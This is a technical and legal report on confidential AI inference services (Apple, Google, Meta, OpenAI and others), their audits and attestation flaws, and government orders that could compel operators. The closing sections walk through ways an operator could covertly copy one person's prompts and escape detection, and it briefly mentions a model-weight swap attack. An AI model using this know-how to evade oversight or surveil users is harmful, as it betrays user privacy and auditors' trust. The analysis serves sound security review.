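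| Can the user's device refuse an unlisted server? | Yes | Not by itself; Google's servers check the software | Yes | Yes | No; customers can check only their own software |
| What hides the user's identity? | Blind signatures; Cloudflare and Fastly relays | Blind signatures; Cloudflare and Fastly relays | Anonymous credentials; Fastly relay | Unclear | Nothing; customers have accounts |
| Who has reviewed it? | EY (provisioning only); independent researchers | NCC Group: 11 findings | Trail of Bits: 28 findings; NCC Group: 21 | No full public audit known | NCC Group: no gaps in the design |

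### Keeping out the host and keeping out the author

Suppose a hospital rents a Nitro server and installs its own program for summarising letters. If Amazon's claim holds, Amazon's engineers cannot read the letters, but the hospital's programmers still could by changing the program to save a copy of each one. That is acceptable to the hospital, which only wanted to keep Amazon out.

A WhatsApp user's position is different because Meta both owns the machine and writes the program that summarises the messages. Confidential computing keeps the machine's host out of the program's memory, but it doesn't stop the program from sending copies of the messages to its author. To guard against that, the user's device has to refuse servers running unlisted software, and someone outside Meta has to examine the listed software.

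Google's design keeps out rogue employees but not Google itself. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the public report of NCC Group's review, describe how a phone decides to trust a server:

1. The phone holds a public key that belongs to the service. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key.
2. A server that wants to read requests sends its attestation to Borg Prime, which coordinates all the work on Google's network.
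3. If Borg Prime accepts the attestation, it gives the server a token.
4. Keystore decrypts data for any server with a valid token.

The phone relies on Google's key, while Borg Prime checks the server's software. If Google made Borg Prime give a token to an altered server that copied every request, the phone would still accept the key and send its data. Anderson and colleagues conclude that outsiders will not get user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". In that case, only the relays would still protect users, by making it harder to pick out one person.

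They consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the TPUs, which must process requests in plain text, and could build a leak into the chip. That is true of the hardware, including Apple's chips. The argument is weaker for the software, because building a secret channel into a chip is a much larger job than issuing a false token, and Google could rule out the false token by having phones compare the server's measurements with a public log.

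Google publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle requests. When the service launched, Google also promised to let experts inspect attestation evidence and to make more of its code and binaries available. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* still described the system as closed-source, with no binary to inspect, so most researchers have only the hashes.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, says that the WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and the public key of a log run by another company. The app checks the server's attestation on the phone and refuses to connect if the server's software lacks the log's signature. Meta could still release a harmful program, but it would first have to submit the program's hash to the company that runs the log.

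Confer lets outsiders check more. openinertia's *Confer Image* contains the instructions for building Confer's server software and describes the build as fully reproducible. Apple does not offer this for PCC. The measurement covers the server's entire root filesystem, so a program planted there would change the measurement. According to LLMBase, the cryptographer JP Aumasson praised Confer but found gaps in the documents describing its architecture and the attacks it is meant to resist.

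### The parts of Meta's system that stay private

Meta logs the hashes of its models and system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text) but does not show researchers the models or prompts themselves. Meta points out that neither contains executable code, but a model's weights and system prompt determine what it does with a message and, in Private Processing, some of what leaves the protected machine.

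When the assistant searches the web, the model writes a query based on the user's prompt and the conversation, and the query goes to Meta's ordinary servers in plain text. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters per prompt can leave this way, enough for a name, a diagnosis and an address. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the queries. Users can turn web search off. They can also read the queries in the app, but only after the model has sent them.

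Meta is stricter than Apple about keeping conversation data between requests. PCC's Multi-Turn Agent carries some data over from one request to the next, whereas WhatsApp resends the whole conversation with every request. Meta also turns off the cache that would let its model reuse earlier calculations. These choices require more computation, but no server has to hold a conversation between requests.

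Its protection of users' identities is weaker for some features. For these, WhatsApp picks a server through Fastly's relay but then sends requests directly to the server, which may reveal the user's IP address to Meta. Meta says that in these cases it relies on random selection, a minimum number of servers to choose from and strict limits on retries.

Meta says the system aims for the level of privacy that end-to-end encryption provides, but concedes that the technology gives different guarantees. Digital-rights advocates at the Electronic Frontier Foundation doubt that this is enough. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, hold that the hardware has not settled the matter. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are the isolated areas that confidential computing creates.)

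### A log in another company's hands

Apple runs PCC's log itself, a weakness Meta avoids by having Cloudflare run its log. Meta cannot prepare a special version of the log for one user's phone unless Cloudflare signs it.

But Cloudflare's log, which Meta calls "a simple log maintained by a third party", lacks the tree of hashes that lets outsiders prove nobody has altered an older entry. Apple's log has these cryptographic proofs but, unlike Meta's, has no named outside party signing it. A log with both the proofs and an outside signer would be better than either.

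Meta's log may also not have been working well in the spring of 2026. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 namespaces, the log's separate sections for different components, and reported in May that 30 were still at their first entry number and 10 had never started.

Those numbers are odd if the 40 included the sections in daily use. By Meta's account, the number goes up by one with each Cloudflare signature, and Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn software every three hours, so the section for those lists should gain about eight entries a day. However, the October white paper names only 12 sections, so Secorizon may have looked at some that the live service does not use. The report suggests that outsiders had trouble using the log for its intended purpose, but, as TechRepublic notes, it does not show that Meta could read anyone's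 chats.

### What Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system

Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks reviewing Private Processing before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, with eight rated high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational.

Several of the high-severity flaws let somebody inside Meta alter a server without changing its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the eight:

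- **Settings loaded after the measurement.** A server read some settings only after the hardware had measured its software. An insider could use one of them, LD_PRELOAD, to make the server load a malicious program at start-up, and the attestation would still look correct. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and restricts which characters the others may contain.
- **False hardware descriptions.** The host gives each virtual machine tables describing its devices. A malicious host could invent a device with permission to read protected memory. Meta wrote a new start-up program that checks these tables, so that tampering changes the measurement.
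- **Unverified patch levels.** The WhatsApp app believed whatever version number the processor's firmware reported. Old firmware with known security holes could therefore claim to be up to date. The app now takes the number from a certificate that AMD has signed.
- **Reusable attestations.** An attestation contained nothing to show when the server had made it. Somebody who broke into one server once could copy its attestation and keys, set up a false server anywhere in the world and keep presenting the old attestation. Each attestation now includes a random number from the user's phone, which makes it useless for any other connection.

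The flaw in the settings closely resembles the darwin-init flaw in PCC, which also depended on something the attestation left out. Two companies with large security teams made the same kind of mistake on different hardware, so newer services have probably made it too.

Two of the other high-severity findings concerned the hardware. The system accepted any genuine AMD processor, including one in an attacker's home, and its language-model servers did not verify the attestation of their NVIDIA chips. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in the log, and according to the white paper, a virtual machine shuts down if its GPU fails the check.

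Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all rated low severity or informational, and gave reasons for each. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible server images as high severity. In April 2026 it wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility remained difficult.

NCC Group separately reviewed WhatsApp's AI system and reported 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. The review took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*, which also says that NCC Group approved of the privacy design but warned about its dependence on outside components.

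### What NCC Group found in Google's system

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on Google's service between April and September 2025. They reported 11 findings, of which three were medium severity, four were low and four were informational. Two of the medium-severity flaws would let an attacker exhaust a server's or client's memory, which could interrupt the service but not expose data.

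The third could reveal who sent a request. A phone gets permission from one Google server, then sends its prompt to another through the relay, which hides the phone's address. If only one phone is active at that moment, Google can still match the permission request to the prompt by their timing. Someone who regularly uploads very large documents would also stand out. Google replied that the number of people using the service makes such matching difficult. Anderson and colleagues agreed that this makes the attack harder, but considered timing the most prominent privacy risk because a lone insider might manage the attack and would probably not get caught.

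Google said it was working on the findings. The report lists all 11 as "Reported" and none as fixed. Google had already corrected a flaw in a tool for checking the public ledger. The tool would repeat any text an attacker gave it, so it could display a false result.

Google's 11 findings against Meta's 28 do not show that Google's system is safer, because NCC Group's review of Google excluded the AMD-based platform and the phone apps, the areas where most of Meta's serious flaws were found. The reviewers also lacked direct access to some of Google's systems. To check that a crashing program would not save users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff deliberately crashed three programs. An auditor who needs Google's permission and help to get access can find honest mistakes but would have difficulty detecting deliberate concealment.

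### New services from AI developers

OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the service processes prompts in isolated, attested hardware that OpenAI cannot see into. The service is still in alpha, so it is too early to say how much of its software outsiders will be able to examine.

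OpenAI has also tried to detect dangerous use of its models without reading the prompts, a problem for any AI company that adopts a no-access design. An automated system reviews each request. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives any alert in full, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. Meta takes a stricter approach. It runs any classifiers inside the protected system and hides even the size of their traffic, so that the company cannot guess the results.

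An alert category reveals very little about an ordinary prompt. But if OpenAI could add a category for prompts that mention a particular person, it could use the alerts to search for that person. Customers therefore need to know which categories exist and whether OpenAI can change them without telling anyone.

Anthropic's EFS, announced in September, keeps stored data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends safety alerts to the customer, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Storing data this way does not by itself stop the company running the model from seeing a prompt during processing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* examines that problem, but *OpenPcc* describes the paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy.

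The Canadian developer Cohere said in September that its Model Vault service now prevents both the cloud host and Cohere itself from accessing customers' data. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company plans to publish all the software that serves the models, so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. Until then, customers have to trust Cohere's statement that the company cannot access their data.

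Some smaller providers already sell inference on confidential hardware. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers after HD Moore planted fake secrets in AI prompts. One of them was apparently Phala, which runs only this kind of service. A stolen secret shows that prompts sent to such a provider can still leak, but it does not prove that anyone broke the protected hardware, because the leak could happen before the prompt gets there.

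*Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) examined the encrypted route offered by another provider, Venice. The attestation was genuine, but the gateway compiled its code at start-up, so the measurement did not identify the exact program that ran. The attestation also could not show whether the operator had installed a key for remote administrator access. Users of the service would have more evidence than an ordinary provider offers, but they could not rule out a remote shell, which Apple removed from PCC.

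## What governments can order a service operator to do

Removing administrators' access stops employees from reading users' requests, but the company still has to obey the law. A government can order an operator to hand something over or change its system (compulsion). The protection a no-access design gives users depends on what the order demands.

### Five kinds of order

| What the operator must do | Example of a legal power | How the operator can challenge it |
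|---|---|---|
| Hand over data it already holds | US search warrant | Ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant |
| Hand over data as it arrives | US wiretap order | Argue in court that the tap would disrupt the service |
| Write or sign software | Order under the US All Writs Act | Ask the judge to withdraw the order, then appeal |
| Keep or build the ability to comply | UK technical capability notice | Ask the Home Secretary for a review, or bring a claim in a special tribunal |
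| Stay silent about an order | Gag attached to a US National Security Letter | Make the government justify the gag in court |

Warrants for stored data are routine. Apple received 16,809 requests from US authorities for account data from July to December 2025, including 8,804 search warrants, according to its transparency report. It challenged or rejected 3,043 of the requests at least in part, and provided content such as photos, emails or device backups in 7,845 cases. Investigators applying for a warrant can ask Apple to preserve an account, and Apple then keeps a copy of its current contents for 90 days.

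Wiretap orders are much rarer, and Apple received one for an account in those six months. Apple can intercept iCloud email but not iMessage or FaceTime, which are end-to-end encrypted. US law requires a company's help with a wiretap to cause "a minimum of interference" with its service. In 2003 a federal appeals court relied on this wording in a case where the FBI had listened to people through their car's emergency-assistance system. The court ruled that the judge should not have ordered the company to help, because the system didn't work properly for the customer while the FBI was listening.

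The FBI can use a National Security Letter to demand subscriber details, but not the content of messages, without a judge's approval. It can also forbid the company to mention the letter. Apple's *Legal Process Guidelines* (2025) say that Apple requests court review of any gag with no end date, and that the government then has 30 days to explain why the gag should stay. If the company wins the review, it can talk about the letter, but the demand remains in force.

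The other two kinds of order have each led to a major dispute with Apple.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Police shot both attackers dead, and the FBI recovered Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5C that belonged to the county government. Apple gave the FBI the phone's iCloud backups, but the latest was made six weeks before the attack. Any newer data was on the phone, encrypted with a key that depended on Farook's passcode. The phone imposed increasing delays between wrong guesses, and it might have been set to erase its data after ten.

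On 16 February 2016, magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help under the All Writs Act, a law from 1789 that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. Apple had to do three things:

- turn off the automatic erasure
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand
- remove the software's delays between guesses.

The order suggested that Apple write and sign a special version of the iPhone's software that would work only on this phone. Apple's signature was essential because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed, as is also true of PCC's original nodes.

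Apple asked the court to withdraw the order nine days later. It argued mainly that Congress had never given courts this power. A 1994 law, CALEA, makes telephone companies build in the ability to wiretap but exempts information services, and Congress had since considered wider duties without enacting them. Apple argued that a judge could not use a general law from 1789 to impose a duty that Congress had not enacted.

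Apple also relied on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that required a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under that decision, judges consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be and whether the government needs its help. Apple argued that it was no more closely connected to Farook's phone than General Motors is to a company car that a criminal drives to work. It estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to create the software, and said the government had not shown that it had exhausted other options. It added that once the software existed, prosecutors and foreign governments would demand it for other phones.

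US courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, so Apple also argued that forcing it to write and sign code it considered dangerous violated its constitutional right to free speech.

The government replied that it wanted software for one phone, and that Apple was responsible for the burden because it had designed phones that only Apple could help open. In a footnote, the government offered to do the programming itself if Apple preferred to hand over its source code and signing key. That would have been a far greater concession, because whoever holds the key can sign software for other phones.

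A magistrate judge in New York, James Orenstein, had reached the opposite conclusion in a drug case. On 29 February, he refused to order Apple to extract data from a locked iPhone, even though the phone ran an older system that Apple could get into without writing new software. He accepted Apple's argument about Congress and held that all three considerations from the 1977 decision also favoured the company.

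Neither case reached an appeals court. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked to postpone it because an outside party had shown it a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later it said the method had worked and asked Pym to withdraw her order. In New York, the government asked a higher judge to overrule Orenstein, then dropped the request in April after someone supplied the passcode.

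The question remains open in the United States. Orenstein's reasoning may persuade other judges but does not bind them, and Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. Apple states in its guidelines that, apart from one California statute, it "has not identified any established legal authority" that requires it to extract data for investigators.

If a US court ordered Apple to write software for PCC, some of Apple's arguments would be weaker than they were in 2016. Apple had sold Farook's phone and no longer possessed it, but Apple runs PCC and receives users' requests there. Its argument that compliance would be too burdensome might be stronger, though, because altered server software could affect many users besides the suspect.

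### The UK notice on encrypted backups

In the UK, section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice can require the company to remove encryption it has applied itself. The Home Secretary must first consider whether this is feasible and what it would cost, and a senior judge must approve the notice. Even with a notice in place, investigators need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain someone's files.

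The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. Apple normally holds the keys to iCloud backups, photos and notes, so it can decrypt them when it receives a warrant. When a user turns the setting on, the keys stay on the user's devices, so Apple can no longer decrypt the data.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, Apple's optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. Later that month Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK. Martin writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026) that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature, although the details of the notice are still secret.

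Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the claim secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 and revealed who the parties were and what the case was about. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate complaint that the campaign group brought with Liberty and two others.

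On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' encrypted data. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the UK had issued a new notice in September. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a summary by the news site anoni.net, the new notice is believed to apply only to the UK.

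The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of what its judges call "a change of circumstances", and Apple began a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), ruled on whether the government could continue to "neither confirm nor deny" that it had given Apple a notice, and confirmed that it had. Newspapers had reported the notice, citing government sources, and the judges inferred that ministers or officials had authorised those briefings. They remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

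The ruling didn't decide whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret. Apple questions whether the government can use the Act to regulate the security features a company offers its customers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The parties expect to agree on a timetable for a full hearing in the first half of 2027. New UK users still cannot turn the feature on. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but had not set a deadline by 19 November.

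After the judgment, a government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators. That describes iCloud reasonably well, since Apple could decrypt backups for years before it introduced the feature in 2022. It fits PCC less well because Apple designed PCC from the start so that the company could not read requests. But the Act is not limited to preserving old abilities, and the government could use a differently worded notice to try to create a new one.

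If Apple received a similar notice for PCC, it might withdraw the service from that country, much as it closed Advanced Data Protection to new UK users after the iCloud notice. Those users' backups stayed in a form that Apple can decrypt. If Apple withdrew PCC, users would lose the larger models, but the government would gain no readable requests unless Apple replaced PCC with an ordinary cloud service.

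### Directives under section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, first approves the government's general procedures for up to a year. Agencies then identify targets by details such as an email address or phone number and send a directive to a company that can supply their communications. The US intelligence director's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

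A directive can require "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, and the company must keep the collection secret. The wording covers stored messages and new ones as they arrive. No published ruling settles whether "assistance" can include rewriting software to remove a protection.

A company can challenge a directive in the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to enforce it. Yahoo brought such a challenge in 2007 and 2008 under an earlier version of the law and lost. Documents released in 2014 show that the government had asked for a fine of $250,000 a day if Yahoo continued to refuse.

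In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that can receive directives under Section 702, which already covered telephone companies, email providers and firms that sell computer storage or processing to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the new definition adds any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. Congress made exceptions for homes, hotels and similar public accommodation, community facilities, and places that serve food. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the change lets the government compel "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use the new definition only for the type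 of provider that had prompted it, but the statute does not contain that promise.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, and that the court can still punish a company for disobeying. The court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

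The government wants Congress to renew section 702 before then. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported on 18 November that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Twenty-seven groups opposed this in a letter announced in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Congress had not decided when Baratta wrote. One bill would renew section 702 unchanged, while another would narrow the definition of a service provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

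### What this could mean for Google Cloud

Section 702 already covered Google before 2024 because Google sells computer storage and processing to the public. The wider definition of a service provider that Congress adopted that year matters more to companies that only house the equipment. In April 2024 the New York Times reported that Congress had changed the definition because a data centre had successfully resisted a directive. The new wording could well cover the colocation companies that house Apple's own PCC nodes, since their staff have physical access to the servers.

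If an agency directed Google to hand over a foreign journalist's PCC requests, Google would find it hard to comply. The agency would probably start with the journalist's email address, but PCC's relays and blind signatures hide the user's identity from the nodes. If the protections work, Google can provide encrypted traffic, encrypted memory and the times messages passed through, none of which contains a readable prompt.

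The government can also use a directive to demand facilities and assistance. Google controls the buildings and makes one of the chips used to verify the servers, so the government could ask it for physical access or help with attestation. Google could object that the law doesn't allow this, but the dispute would be secret, and Apple might not find out.

Apple's contracts require its service providers to handle government requests for Apple's data as strictly as Apple does. Google therefore has a duty to check requests and challenge bad ones, but a contract cannot override a valid order or a gag order. Because PCC's Google Cloud regions are undisclosed, outsiders don't know which other countries' courts have authority over the servers.

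If section 702 lapsed for good, the government could still get court orders requiring hosts to help with surveillance. It would generally need an individual order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent, so the number of people affected would probably fall sharply. The older part of the law that governs these orders also lets the court require a landlord or custodian to provide technical assistance.

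### What Apple's records show about PCC

No order concerning PCC is publicly known. Apple's guidelines for US investigators, published in October 2025, describe 27 categories of information, from gift cards to iMessage, but none is PCC or Apple Intelligence. Apple's transparency report for the second half of 2025 does not mention PCC either.

For those six months, Apple reports between 500 and 999 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, covering between 77,500 and 77,999 accounts. Apple says it answers these orders with information from iCloud, which implies that it did not hand over prompts from PCC in response. The law prevents Apple from giving more detail about what the orders sought. The period also ended before PCC came to Google Cloud, and Apple's figures would not include a directive addressed to Google.

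Apple's transparency report is less useful for detecting an order to change PCC. It counts requests in 17 categories, such as requests for account data or account deletion, but none covers orders to write software or maintain a technical capability, so the UK's notice to Apple would not have appeared in it. The report does list between 2,000 and 2,499 UK content warrants that Apple received under an agreement between the UK and the US. Apple must wait six months before publishing that figure and may give it only in bands of 500.

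### "Apple cannot hand over what it does not have"

Companies with strong encryption often answer government demands with this argument, and it can work. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena about one account. It supplied the date the account was created and the date it last connected, because it had nothing else. For the argument to protect PCC's users from every kind of order, four things would have to be true:

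1. The order asks for data and not for work.
2. Apple has no copy of the data.
3. Apple cannot get a copy with the system it has now.
4. Nobody can make Apple change the system.

If a PCC node has deleted a hospital letter after summarising it, Apple has no copy in PCC to produce in response to a warrant for stored data. A preservation request doesn't help investigators either, since it covers only data that exists when Apple receives it.

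PCC avoids creating another copy of the letter for investigators to find, but it cannot protect any copies Apple already holds. If the letter was in the Notes app, and the user syncs notes through iCloud and has not turned on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can decrypt it. Investigators with a warrant for the iCloud account would then get the letter, and probably the summary if the user saved it there.

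A court can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, because news publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI had to keep new conversations until September. It could comply because it already stored conversations, but Apple would have to change PCC's server software to comply with a similar order.

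The argument that Apple cannot hand over data it cannot access is only partly convincing against a wiretap order. Apple cannot decrypt an iMessage in transit between two devices, but a PCC node holds each prompt in plain text while the model runs. Apple could truthfully tell the court that it has no tool for copying the text out. The government might reply that Apple could build one, and the dispute would then be about whether Apple must change its system.

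The San Bernardino case showed that having no data does not protect a company from an order to write software. Everyone agreed that Apple had neither Farook's passcode nor the newer files on his phone, which was why the FBI wanted Apple's engineers to write software and Apple to sign it. Apple argued that the law did not allow such an order, and no higher US court has decided whether that is right.

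A technical capability notice is aimed even more directly at what the company cannot do. If Apple tells the Home Secretary that it cannot decrypt a backup, it is describing the problem the notice is meant to solve. Apple can argue that the demand is unlawful, disproportionate or impractical, as it is doing in the UK, but these arguments concern the fourth condition and could fail.

A government can also forbid an operator to discuss an order, even if the operator lacks the data. Carmichael and colleagues quote a letter to the UK tribunal in which two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, described how this affected Apple. Apple had asked the UK government for permission to discuss the matter with US officials and lawmakers. The UK allowed it to brief the attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but prohibited it from discussing the details with Congress.

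## How an operator could be compelled to change its own system

Suppose a government ordered Apple to supply one journalist's PCC requests and tell nobody, and Apple challenged the order and lost. No court is known to have upheld such an order for PCC, but if one did, what technical steps would Apple have to take, and could anyone outside the company find out?

PCC doesn't store users' past requests, so Apple would have nothing to hand over unless it changed something. It could alter the server software, certify a false server, alter the journalist's phone, or change the settings on running nodes. It could also pool records with a relay company, let somebody into a data centre, or shut the service down.

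### Releasing server software that copies requests

Apple could comply most directly by writing a PCC release that saves certain prompts and sends them out. It would sign the release, add its true measurement to the transparency log and install it across the fleet, as it does with every release, so it wouldn't have to forge anything.

Only Apple would have to take part in changing the system. Based on its 2016 estimate for the iPhone software the FBI wanted, fewer than a dozen employees might make the change in a few weeks. Their work would leave records inside the company because PCC's code passes through shared development tools such as GitHub and Jenkins before it reaches the nodes, according to the system description Apple gave its auditors. The staff who review what data may leave a node would also have to cooperate or fail to notice the change.

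Seen from outside, the operation might run like this:

- **Day 0:** Apple logs the measurement and the nodes start running the release. Anyone watching the log sees a new entry, but its hash looks no different from that of a routine update.
- **Day 30:** The investigators have what they wanted. Apple installs a clean release and logs that too.
- **Day 90:** Apple's deadline for publishing the altered binary arrives.
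- **Day 104:** A researcher who started at once and needed two weeks finds the copying code, 74 days after the copying stopped.

The wait could be shorter, because Apple promises to publish sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. It could also be much longer, because two weeks is an optimistic estimate for analyzing machine code without symbols, and nobody outside Apple is required to do it.

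As Apple describes it, a phone checks that a node's measurement is in the public log before sending it data. This doesn't enforce publication of the matching binary, which depends on Apple keeping its promise to publish server software. Apple calls that promise an "enforceable guarantee" because devices send data only to nodes running publicly listed software, but it describes no check that anyone can download the binary. Phones could not require such a check on day 0 without breaking Apple's own timetable.

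If the order also forbade Apple to publish the binary, researchers would see on day 91 that the log listed a release whose software Apple hadn't published. That would be a serious warning sign, but they couldn't tell what the release had done.

### Picking out one person by what they write

Target diffusion hides who sent a request and spreads requests across the fleet. Neither protection helps once every node runs the altered release, because the release can look for the journalist in the decrypted prompt. Dittmar and colleagues found that the Mail app uses PCC to summarise emails and suggest replies. An email usually names its recipient in the greeting, so the release needs only one extra rule to save a copy of any prompt containing the journalist's name.

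The copying could be very narrow. Suppose, using invented figures, that PCC handles 100 million requests a day. The journalist sends 20 of them, and 15 contain the journalist's name. Other people's prompts mention the name once in every 10 million requests, or about ten times a day. The release then saves about 25 prompts a day. At 4 KB each, that is about 100 KB a day across the fleet. With 10,000 nodes, the average node saves one prompt about every 400 days.

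Testing would probably miss this. A researcher who sent a million ordinary prompts to the release in Apple's virtual environment would have about a one in ten chance of triggering the copying. Reading the code works better, but the release could contain a hash of the name instead of the name, and compare it with hashes of the words in each prompt. A reviewer would find the suspicious comparison without learning whose name it was checking for, though hashing the names of well-known journalists might identify the person.

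The altered nodes could also save the five prompts without the name. If they shared the eligibility token from one matching prompt, they could save everything else that device sent until the token changed, usually days later.

Installing altered software on every node would not break Apple's non-targetability requirement as written, because it is a broad attack on the whole system. The software would search everyone's prompts, even if it kept only one person's. The requirement makes it more likely that somebody will notice the attack, but it doesn't stop the software from selecting one person's prompts.

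### Certifying a false node

Apple could leave the real nodes unchanged and add a computer whose key it falsely certifies as belonging to a PCC node. That computer could run any software while reporting the measurements of a clean release, so nothing unusual would enter the log.

Producing the false certificate would require people from three Apple teams to get around the five checks on each node and deceive the outside observer. They might try to alter the toolkit that performs the checks, but each ceremony begins by confirming that the staff are using an approved version. The next ceremony should also reveal any certificate signed in secret.

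Outsiders have no known way to recognise the certificate as false. The auditors might find it, but slowly. Their report for the year to 30 April 2026 is dated 25 June. If the previous quarter's report covered the period up to 31 January, no published audit would have covered a false certificate issued on 1 February until 144 days later.

One false node could also decrypt only a small share of requests, one in 200 in the earlier illustration of 10,000 nodes and 50-node lists. To be sure of decrypting the journalist's requests, Apple would have to make the load balancer put the false node on every user's list. Pooling a thousand lists would expose this almost immediately, but nobody is known to be doing so.

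On Google Cloud, the false node would also have to be listed in the hardware ledger. If Apple's two-root rule applies, the node would need a signature from a second company too.

### Changing the software on the phone

Apple also writes the software that checks the servers. Dittmar and colleagues identified a program on iPhones and Macs, privatecloudcomputed, that validates the servers' attestations and sends the requests. Apple could issue an update that makes this program skip the log check or accept one extra key. The journalist's phone would then encrypt requests for a server that other phones would reject.

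An update to the phone's software needs only Apple's signature. PCC's log covers only server software, so it would not record the change. Apple's update system also authorises each installation for a particular device, so it can identify the phone, which PCC's nodes cannot do. In 2016, the FBI asked for something similar, software that would run on only one iPhone.

If Apple sent the change to everyone, researchers could find it within days or weeks. They know what the checks should look like because Apple released the source code of Thimble, the project that includes the checking program, as AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reported. Dittmar and colleagues used a special iPhone for security researchers to confirm their analysis of the shipped version. Researchers would probably miss a change sent to a single phone, because somebody would have to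 examine that phone, and an ordinary iPhone gives its owner little access to the system software.

A government that could force such an update would have little need to compromise PCC, since the altered phone could send out the journalist's notes and messages before encrypting them. No server design can protect users from a company that is willing to alter their phones in this way, and every encrypted messaging app on the phone is equally exposed.

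### Changing settings and data files

The darwin-init flaw showed that an approved program can leak information if somebody changes its settings. An order could require Apple to make such a change deliberately. Apple might not need to release new software, and perhaps only a few engineers who manage the fleet's configuration would have to know.

PCC's design limits what a changed setting could do. Before handling user data, a node enters what Apple calls Restricted Execution Mode, in which only programs with a defined policy can run. A changed setting can only affect which of their existing functions these programs perform. It cannot start a debugger or an administrator's tool, and if none of the approved programs contains code that can send out a prompt, no setting can make them send one.

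Apple could add an option that looks harmless, such as a more detailed diagnostic mode, in one release and turn it on later. A reviewer could find the option in the binary but would not know whether Apple had turned it on in the live servers.

An operator could also be compelled to change a data file instead of a program. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, includes a Private Filter Service that other parts of PCC use to check whether an item is probably in a set. There is no sign that Apple uses it to look for people. But if Apple can update the set without a new release, it could add a name without changing any program's measurement. The result of a match would still have to get out of PCC. If a match only raised a count in an approved metric, investigators would learn that someone had mentioned the name, but not what they had written.

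Models also reach the nodes as files. Trail of Bits has demonstrated an attack, Sleepy Pickles, that swaps a model's weights as a program loads the model. PCC's integrity checks should stop an outsider from doing this, but Apple decides which models pass those checks.

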